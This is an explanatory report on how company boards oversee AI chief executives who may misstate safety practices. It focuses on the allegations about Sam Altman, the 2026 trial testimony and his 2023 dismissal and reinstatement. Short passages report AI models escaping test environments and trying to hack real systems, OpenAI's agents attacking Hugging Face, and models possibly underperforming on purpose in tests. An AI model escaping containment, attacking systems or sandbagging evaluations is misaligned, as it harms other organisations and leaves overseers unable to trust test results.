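# Board oversight and removal of AI company leaders who misrepresent safety practices

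## What does a company board do, and what counts as misrepresenting safety practices?

A chief executive tells the directors of an AI company that a safety panel has approved three new features of a model. One director asks for the paperwork and finds that the panel approved only one. No customer is known to have been harmed. The chief executive may have lied, or he may have repeated in good faith what a subordinate told him. The directors can dismiss him, reprimand him or change the rules for releasing features, but he holds much of the information they need to decide.

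The case is based on an allegation about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and three enhancements to its model GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes the allegation. Bret Taylor, who later became OpenAI's chair, has answered criticism of Altman by citing an independent review, which he says found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over "product safety or security" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*). A similar case could arise at any frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

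### The board and the person it supervises

A board of directors oversees a company. It appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, can remove them, and approves the company's largest decisions. The chief executive runs the company day to day, hires the other executives, and often sits on the board. Most of the other directors have jobs elsewhere and meet a few times a year.

An independent director neither works for the company nor has a financial tie to it that could sway a vote. OpenAI's board of November 2023 included both executives and independent directors. Fortune (2023) reported that after removing Altman, the board consisted of one executive, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. An executive on a board sees the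 company's work first hand but ordinarily reports to the chief executive, so voting against the chief executive could put the executive's career at risk. An outside director doesn't face that risk but sees far less of the work.

Some companies also have a controlling shareholder, a person or body with enough votes to choose the directors. Founders often hold this position through shares that carry extra votes. When the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, they choose the directors who supervise them, so the board has the formal power to dismiss them but little practical ability to use it.

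However they are chosen, directors learn most of what they know about the company from the chief executive, who sets much of the agenda and oversees the employees who write the board's papers and present to it. Directors can't check that a review took place unless they know the company requires one. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board did not get the information it needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. That is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but boards commonly depend on management for information. A bank's directors, for example, hear about its loans from the people who made them.

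### The safety processes a leader might misstate

A safety process is a formal step that a company says it takes to find or limit a model's dangers. There are several kinds, and a company can make a different sort of false statement about each.

Testing before release looks for dangerous abilities and bad tendencies. OpenAI says it arranged outside tests of GPT-5 that covered offensive hacking, laboratory planning, and whether the model would deceive its overseers, among other things. A leader could truthfully tell a board "we tested the model" without disclosing which version the testers had or for how long. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints (versions saved before training was complete) as well as the final launch candidates. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless'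 AI push* relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report that testers of new models were getting days, while testers of GPT-4 had had six months. OpenAI said it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests on "near final" models.

Internal review bodies decide whether a model or feature can be released. OpenAI and Microsoft shared one called the Deployment Safety Board, a panel of reviewers separate from the board of directors. If someone misstates whether the panel approved a release, there should be a record to check the claim against.

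A safety framework is a company's published document on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Companies revise these frameworks, and in April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would handle that risk through its terms of use and monitoring, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the new version also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose) and that the company was quietly reducing its commitments. A company that publishes its new rules has not misstated them, even if the change is unwise, but a leader who kept telling directors that the old tests were in force would be misstating the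 company's rules.

AI companies publish safety reports, known in the industry as system cards, alongside their models to describe how they tested each model and where it might cause trouble. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted in May 2025 that these reports were sometimes missing at launch, published months late or never published. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that some reports mention outside evaluators only in general terms and don't explain how they worked.

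Containment means keeping a model under test in a closed environment, away from real computer systems. Few people gave this much thought until 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of test environments and tried to hack real systems, according to CSET's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), a notice of a Washington Post article. A chief executive might sincerely assure a board that a model could not reach the internet, and be wrong.

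### Kinds of false statement

A misrepresentation is a false statement, or an omission that makes a statement misleading. It can be a lie, a careless error or an honest mistake. Directors can therefore establish that they received a false account before they consider the harder question of what the speaker knew.

The effects of a misleading safety claim depend largely on who hears it. Directors rely on such claims when deciding whether to allow a release or keep a leader. Staff use them to decide whether to raise an alarm, investors whether to buy, regulators whether to open an inquiry, and the public whether to trust the product. The law also treats these audiences differently.

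A statement may concern a present fact, a promise or a forecast, and people often confuse them. In September 2026 Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The company announced its programme in November, and researchers told NPR, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that it fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. If the critics are right, Altman has so far failed to keep his promise, and it is fair to hold that against a leader. It would be a misrepresentation only if he never meant to keep the promise, or if he told people that he had kept it. A forecast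 ("we expect this model to be safe") is even harder to call a misrepresentation, because it can turn out wrong without having been dishonest, provided that the speaker believed it and had grounds for it.

The speaker's state of mind also matters. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud. Carelessness falls between the two, as when a chief executive repeats a claim that one phone call would have corrected. It is a lesser wrong than lying, but it is still a failure at the job for someone whose job includes knowing whether safety reviews took place.

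Omissions are harder to classify. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner accusing Altman of "withholding information", of misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, of "outright lying", which are three separate charges. She says the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Not telling the board may be a serious failure to inform it, but on its own it doesn't make any earlier statement false. She also says, as Fast Company Middle East reported, that Altman did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while "constantly claiming to be an independent board member". If that is accurate, the omission fits the definition of misrepresentation because it made his claim misleading.

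A false statement is material if it is important enough that a reasonable recipient would have decided differently had they known the truth. Parties to a dispute often agree on what someone said but disagree about whether it was material. OpenAI's later directors answered the complaint about ChatGPT by describing it as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They were in effect saying that the board had missed nothing it needed to act on. Toner evidently disagrees. Both views are understandable, because the launch looked small beforehand and enormous a few weeks later. Materiality should be judged by what a sensible director would have done with the information at the time.

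A pattern of incidents can justify a conclusion that no single incident would support, because each one alone is easy to explain away. Toner said that Altman could always offer "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", but that after years of this the four directors who dismissed him concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". A pattern can also mislead, because directors who have begun to distrust someone will more readily mistake confusion for a lie.

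Last, the speaker may correct a false statement or conceal that it was false. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a planned model release, citing safety. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner, a critic of the company's management, said in summary that the company had thought the model was fine and was no longer so sure. She called the decision a good one. People who develop a new technology will sometimes be wrong about it, and if a company punished every correction, people would soon stop making them.

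The table below takes the opening case and changes one thing at a time.

| Feature | In the opening case | One change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | The directors | He also tells investors who are about to buy shares | Graver: more people act on it, and other laws apply |
| Kind of claim | Present fact: the panel "has approved" the features | He says that he expects the panel to approve all three | Much lighter, if he had grounds |
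| State of mind | Unknown | An email shows that he read the panel's refusal the day before | Much graver: a lie becomes the likeliest explanation |
| Statement or omission | Statement | He says truthfully that one feature passed, and leaves out that all three are about to go live | About the same: the directors form much the same false belief |
| Importance | The features are contentious, so directors might have stopped them | The two unapproved features alter the layout of a menu | Trivial, though it needs correcting |
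| Frequency | Once | It is the third such error in a year, each with a plausible excuse | Graver, even if each is small |
| Correction | A director finds out by asking | He writes to the board the next morning to put it right | Much lighter |

The most important factors in the case are whether the leader knew his statement was false and whether he corrected it. Someone who has made an honest mistake has little reason to hide the record, so an attempt to keep the panel's minutes from the director would be some of the best evidence that the leader knew. A quick correction is weaker evidence of an honest mistake, because a liar who expects to be caught may also correct himself quickly.

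The board has a problem to fix even if the chief executive honestly believed that all three features had passed. In that case, nobody in the company told the chief executive that two of them had not, and the next false report will reach the directors the same way.

### Why safety claims are harder to check than accounts

Auditors of financial accounts start from rules on what counts as revenue and can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, though they still failed to prevent the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Safety claims have few such rules or outside checks. Toner told WBOI that there is no "settled science" of how to develop AI safely and that all of the companies are to some extent improvising. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators mostly work under one-off confidential contracts, and that neither the evaluators nor the companies usually publish a detailed account of the dangers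 they are testing against. So "the model passed its safety tests" may mean that it passed tests the company chose, at a threshold the company set. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI has even published the four areas and seven principles it wants its outside assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication.

Outside checking is also very new. The nonprofit METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, lists its assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and the first is dated March 2023. METR takes no payment for this work, but it needs a company's permission to examine anything beyond a released model. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside researchers who investigated had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's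 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other groups would work inside the company.

The terms for one of the four, Apollo Research, limit what it can check and publish. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes further conditions: OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad describes the access as "deep",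 and it probably is by the standards of the past three years, but some of the conditions would be strange in a financial audit.

Brundage and colleagues grade outside audits on four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. An auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the fourth level. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the first level and judge the third and fourth not yet feasible. An outside assessment can therefore catch many errors, but a board cannot yet rely on one to show that nobody deceived the assessors.

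Safety findings also become outdated faster than financial accounts. Companies keep changing their models, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A chief executive who quotes a spring test result in the summer may be describing a model that no longer exists. Test results can also be misleading from the start, since a capable enough model might perform badly on purpose. These problems make an honest mistake about safety more plausible than one about a cash balance, but they also give a dishonest leader an excuse.

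The harm may also come late or never. False financial accounts tend to surface eventually, when the company cannot pay its bills, but a skipped safety review usually has no visible result, because most of the dangers that reviewers look for are rare and most products work. The two unapproved features in the opening case might run for years without trouble. The chief executive could point to those years, even though they would not show that the panel would have approved the features or that the directors would have allowed their release without review.

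## What false statements about safety was OpenAI's chief executive accused of making?

Sam Altman faces four allegations about safety processes at OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former director, says that he repeatedly gave the board wrong information about them. Keach Hagey reported that Altman told directors a review panel, the Deployment Safety Board, had approved three features of GPT-4 when it had approved only one. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the panel had reviewed it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the panel. Altman denies being dishonest.

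The evidence varies a good deal in quality. Some witnesses spoke under oath and others in interviews, and some were repeating what a colleague had told them rather than what they had heard from Altman themselves. Most of the sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the organisation's charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

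### Toner's account of the formal safety processes

Toner made her claim in a podcast interview in May 2024, six months after she and three other directors dismissed Altman. She said he had several times given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had, so the directors could hardly know how well those processes worked or what to change.

Toner sat on the board, so this is first-hand evidence, but it is vague. She did not name the processes or give dates, and she said she couldn't share all her examples. "Inaccurate" is also a milder charge than "outright lying", which she accused him of elsewhere in the interview.

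Her sworn testimony at the trial was no more specific about safety. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying that the dismissal had "no one single cause" and followed a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight". According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors, testified that the directors had little confidence that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions.

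Altman's answer was just as general. When one of Musk's lawyers questioned him, he said he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest and added, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Bret Taylor replied that the old board did not act over product safety, but this only partly answers Toner's complaint, because a director can think a product harmless and still object to being misinformed about who checked it.

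### The three GPT-4 features

Of the public incidents, the one Hagey reports about the three features best fits Toner's description, because it involves a statement to the directors about a formal safety process. Whether the panel had approved a feature is a matter of fact, which leaves little room for differing interpretations.

The public knows of this incident through journalism, so readers have to trust Hagey and her sources. The panel's record of what it had approved, and when, would be far better evidence. If the record matched Hagey's account, it would show that Altman gave the directors false information.

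A false statement wouldn't establish that the chief executive lied, since he might have mistaken a favourable discussion for a decision or repeated someone else's error. He made a general denial at the trial, so it is unclear which explanation, if any, he would give.

### The test in India

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, which studied how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people at most intellectual work). On 7 May 2026 she testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a large risk, but she said OpenAI needed to set "strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were reliably following its safety processes.

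Campbell's testimony is sworn evidence that a company skipped a review, but TechCrunch's account of it doesn't include any statement by Altman. Microsoft released the model and shared with OpenAI the panel that should have reviewed it.

TechCrunch nevertheless describes the release as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. It would count as a misrepresentation only if he knew about the missed review and let the directors go on believing that the panel reviewed everything it was supposed to. If he learned of it when they did, the company's controls were at fault. The directors would still have had good reason to be annoyed, because a chief executive ought to find out quickly when a partner bypasses a safety review.

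David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, told the court that "what matters is the process issue" and that a company that promises safety reviews must carry them out. His point is still sensible, but it is about whether OpenAI followed its rules and doesn't show what Altman told anyone about them.

### What Murati says Altman told her about the lawyers

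The strongest evidence concerns a statement Altman made to Murati, an executive. In a video deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) played in court on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth. She answered "No", according to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, a report for The Verge.

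Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she testified. To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model.

Murati said under oath that Altman made the claim to her directly, and it would be hard to get better evidence of a private conversation without a recording or a written message. But she knows what the lawyers had decided only from Kwon, so his own account would carry more weight on that point. Altman may have lied to her, mistaken a loose remark by Kwon for clearance, or misunderstood through wishful thinking.

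The statement was clearly material, because if Murati had believed it, she would have had no reason to send the model to the panel. She checked, which kept an unreviewed model from going out on this occasion.

Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead with clarity and not undermine her in a very hard job. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid and truthful by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always". She also agreed that he had pitted executives against one another. For a director, management and safety are harder to separate than she suggests, because a safety review can only work if the people who send models to it get accurate information about which models it covers.

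Peters doesn't name the model, but it was very probably GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, shortly before the dismissal. A memo that the directors had already read by then describes the same episode and names GPT-4 Turbo.

### The Sutskever memo

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote the memo for the board's independent members. Lawyers questioned him about it under oath on 1 October 2025, and an online forum has published part of the session as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he had been discussing Altman with Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He sent all three 52 pages by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

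On the first page of his memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying," undermined his executives, and pitted them against one another. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

Accounts of the memo's length differ. A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 described an annotated file of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled from internal messages, documents and photographs. The magazine may have counted the memo together with a similar one about Brockman, which Sutskever testified he also sent to the board. This is an inference, but it would reconcile the two figures and leave a plausible length of about 18 pages for the Brockman memo.

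Sutskever said that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever provided the documentation behind the directors' decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a short summary of a report in The Verge.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", which deals with GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board. All of its screenshots had come from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model, and he had come to realise that he did not know whether Altman had wanted it to. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," he said.

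Other claims in the memo had even weaker support. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job running Y Combinator, a start-up investor, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his only source for a claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer. When Eddy asked why he hadn't checked it with Brockman, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him.

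Sutskever conceded a good deal in this exchange but did not withdraw the accusation. Eddy asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now thinks of second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". The memo did, however, suggest people the directors might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew, another senior figure at OpenAI. At the trial Sutskever again confirmed what he had written. Reuters reported that he had been thinking about acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time".

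The memo doesn't add a second witness to the GPT-4 Turbo episode, because Sutskever was passing on what Murati said in 2023 and later repeated under oath. But it does show that she made the complaint while she still worked for Altman and before she started her own company, so she can't have invented it to help a competitor at the trial. If the screenshots include messages Kwon wrote at the time, they would be better evidence of what the lawyers thought than anyone's memory.

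### Complaints about other matters

The directors had other complaints about Altman's candour, which did not concern safety processes but did bear on how far the board could trust anything he said. McCauley told the court that Altman had not informed the directors of the decision to launch ChatGPT, and that they worried about potential conflicts of interest he had not disclosed. Toner had made similar complaints in 2024 about the launch and about Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund.

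Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also raised conflicts of interest at the trial, highlighting OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman has a financial stake: the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, whose board he chaired until recently. Letting the directors believe that he had no such stakes could be a misrepresentation, though merely owning them isn't.

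The allegation about Toner's seat is closer to a plain charge of lying. In October 2023 she published a paper that included some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. According to TechCrunch's account of the testimony, Altman then told another director, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley knows best whether she wanted that, but the director who heard Altman's claim would be the best witness to what he said.

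Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, that he discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and that at one point he supported the idea. The alleged lie therefore concerns only McCauley's opinion, not whether anyone else wanted Toner to leave. Toner thinks the press has overplayed the episode, which she places in late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman.

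A wish to avoid conflict could explain several of these incidents without a plan to deceive. TechCrunch reported that Sutskever, Murati and others had complained about Altman's conflict-averse management style. Someone who dislikes confrontation may say whatever ends an awkward conversation soonest, perhaps that the lawyers have already settled the question or that a colleague already agrees. Even if that explains his behavior, the directors still couldn't rely on what he told them.

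The complaints would be more persuasive if the people making them had not talked to each other. Sutskever and Murati had discussed Altman at length before Sutskever talked to the directors, and the directors had read a file made up largely of Murati's screenshots. They could have influenced each other's memories of events. Even so, Murati and McCauley each testified to something they had experienced themselves, and the two incidents are largely unrelated.

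The table grades the evidence for each alleged statement and gives the record or witness that would do most to settle it.

| Alleged statement | Made to | Evidence | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information about formal safety processes | The directors | First-hand but unsworn, with no particulars; sworn only as a general complaint about candour | Board papers, compared with the safety teams' records |
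| The panel had approved three GPT-4 features | The directors | Reported by a journalist; a director is said to have checked the paperwork | The panel's record of approvals, and Altman's messages from that time |
| None known, about the test in India | Nobody, so far as is known | Sworn evidence of the missed review; none of a false statement | The date on which Altman learned of it |
| Lawyers had cleared a model to skip the panel | Murati | Sworn and first-hand on Altman's words; second-hand on the lawyers' view; screenshots exist | Kwon's testimony, or his messages |
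| McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | Another director | Sworn and first-hand on McCauley's wishes; second-hand on Altman's words | Testimony from the director who heard it |

### What the witnesses stood to gain or lose

Almost everyone in this dispute had a stake in it. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI described his lawsuit as sour grapes intended to help xAI, his AI company. His motives would be a good reason to distrust his testimony about Altman, but they matter less for Murati's evidence, which she gave under oath and had already shared with colleagues in 2023.

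Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, so damage to Altman could help her. But she criticised the directors for dismissing him and said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone who thinks the dismissal was a mistake has less reason to exaggerate the grounds for it. Her position at the time is less clear, because the summary of The Verge's report says that she was in touch with Altman about a possible return while privately supporting the board's original decision.

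Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started an AI company, Safe Superintelligence. He also told the court that he owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so testimony that hurt the company could cost him a lot of money. Within days of voting to dismiss Altman, he signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and he later expressed regret for his part in the affair. He said at the trial that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which is compatible with still believing everything in the memo.

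Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman came back and obviously want to justify their decision. Eddy also tried to link Toner to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about its connection with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. Sutskever said he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association. It is fair to raise possible bias, but it has no bearing on whether the panel approved three features or one.

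Campbell left after OpenAI disbanded her team. Under cross-examination, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

Altman had the most to lose of anyone who testified. His job was at stake, and OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kwon's evidence could do the most to confirm or undermine Murati's, but he still works for Altman and reportedly joined other executives in pressing for a new board after the dismissal. D'Angelo, who probably asked for the screenshots, voted to dismiss Altman but then stayed on the board that took him back.

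### What the trial decided

Musk lost his lawsuit on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had filed it too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

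The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman was dishonest. The jurors could have found that Musk sued too late whether they believed Murati, Altman, or neither of them. Once they had made that finding, they had no need to weigh three weeks of evidence about Altman's character, and two hours would have been a short time to do so.

A ruling on the merits might not have helped much either. Musk claimed that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. A court would have had to consider what Altman and Brockman owed to the charity and its early donors, but it could have found for either side without deciding what Altman told Murati about the lawyers or what he told the directors about GPT-4. His truthfulness came into the case mainly because Musk's lawyers used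 it to challenge his credibility as a witness and his fitness to run OpenAI.

The trial gave the public evidence it would not otherwise have had, some of it from people who had said little about the dismissal before. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal. An appeal would probably depend on when the three years began, and the court would have little reason to consider whether Altman had told the truth about safety reviews.

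## Why was the 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive reversed within five days?

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman took him back because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign and Microsoft was ready to hire them. By 20 November 2023, three days after the vote to dismiss him, keeping him out would have put the company's survival at risk. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and no court, regulator or shareholder overruled them.

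### The five days

A nonprofit's board controlled the business behind ChatGPT, so investors and employees had no vote on who ran it. Bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the directors remove any fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. OpenAI (2023) stated in its announcement of the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held the smallest possible majority on a board of six, where the other two directors were Altman and Brockman. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left the board earlier in 2023. Had they stayed, the four would have needed a fifth vote.

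At about noon in California on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas. Sutskever told him that he was out and that the announcement was about to appear, which gave him between five and ten minutes' notice. Altman asked how he could help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Hao interviewed about 260 people for the book, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees.

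The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. They said they reached this conclusion after a "deliberative review process", but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though he was supposed to stay at the company and report to her. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers left with him.

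By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. The Verge reported that they agreed in principle to resign and then let a deadline pass. Investors including Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global wanted him back. Altman worked from his San Francisco house with lawyers, former employees, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. According to The New Yorker, he insisted more than once that every director who had supported his removal should leave the board.

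On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati had been in charge for two days and, as Fortune (2023) reported, was already moving to rehire him. During his absence Altman texted her, asking whether things were going "directionally good or bad". She replied "Sam this is very bad", according to trial evidence quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

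The directors looked for a new chief executive, but Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI reportedly turned them down. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which the rival company would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed this at the trial and said he was "not excited" about merging, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to negotiate. That night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear promised to investigate the dismissal, so even their own appointee did not regard the directors' explanation as complete.

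Microsoft responded by giving Altman a new AI research team to run, with Brockman and the three researchers on it. On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal on 21 November, and Altman was back the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a member. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

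The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back. Altman had wanted all four directors who opposed him to resign, but he accepted three resignations. Bloomberg reported during the talks that his return depended on the board absolving him of wrongdoing, but he agreed to an investigation of his conduct instead.

### Why the directors could not use their power

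The directors could legally have kept Shear and refused to resign, but if everyone who signed the letter had quit, OpenAI would have had 25 employees left.

Employees who threaten to quit together usually have to find new jobs one at a time, which makes the threat hard to carry out. Microsoft removed this difficulty by proposing to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI with computing at a steep discount, so employees who moved could expect to have the computing power they needed. They did not have to move in the end, and in a message OpenAI published a week after his return, Altman told them that the company had not lost a single employee.

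Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees had few other chances to sell theirs. The Information later reported that the purchase would go ahead.

The 745 people who signed probably had reasons besides money. Many had worked with Altman for years, and he had brought in the investment that paid for their research. Toner says employees were also told that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned with a new board, and that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. Both explanations may be true of some signatories, but she has an obvious interest in believing that the employees did not freely reject her decision. The number of signatures shows how much pressure the directors faced, but it is poor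 evidence about Altman's honesty, since few of the signatories could have seen the memo or the screenshots behind the vote.

The directors had given employees very little reason to support the dismissal. An internal memo obtained by Axios weakened their case further by stating that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance". An employee who read the memo alongside the public statement would have known only that Altman had been less than candid about something that apparently wasn't misconduct.

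Microsoft had invested over $13 billion, but it knew hardly more and received little notice of the dismissal. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice" and that the directors could have told him about the incidents behind it. He repeatedly asked them for details and got no meaningful answer, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, which takes its title from his description of the episode. He was also "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse".

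Witnesses disagree about how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's reinstatement. Nadella said he never demanded it, while McCauley recalled that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been". Both accounts may be true, because Nadella had little need to demand anything once he had offered Altman a laboratory and jobs for his colleagues. He could also reasonably say that he was protecting Microsoft's customers in case OpenAI fell apart.

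The directors probably would not have prevailed even if they had published their evidence. Murati and Sutskever had supplied that evidence, yet both signed the letter. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. But both she and Sutskever already believed that Altman had been less than honest, and they changed sides because they thought the company was about to collapse.

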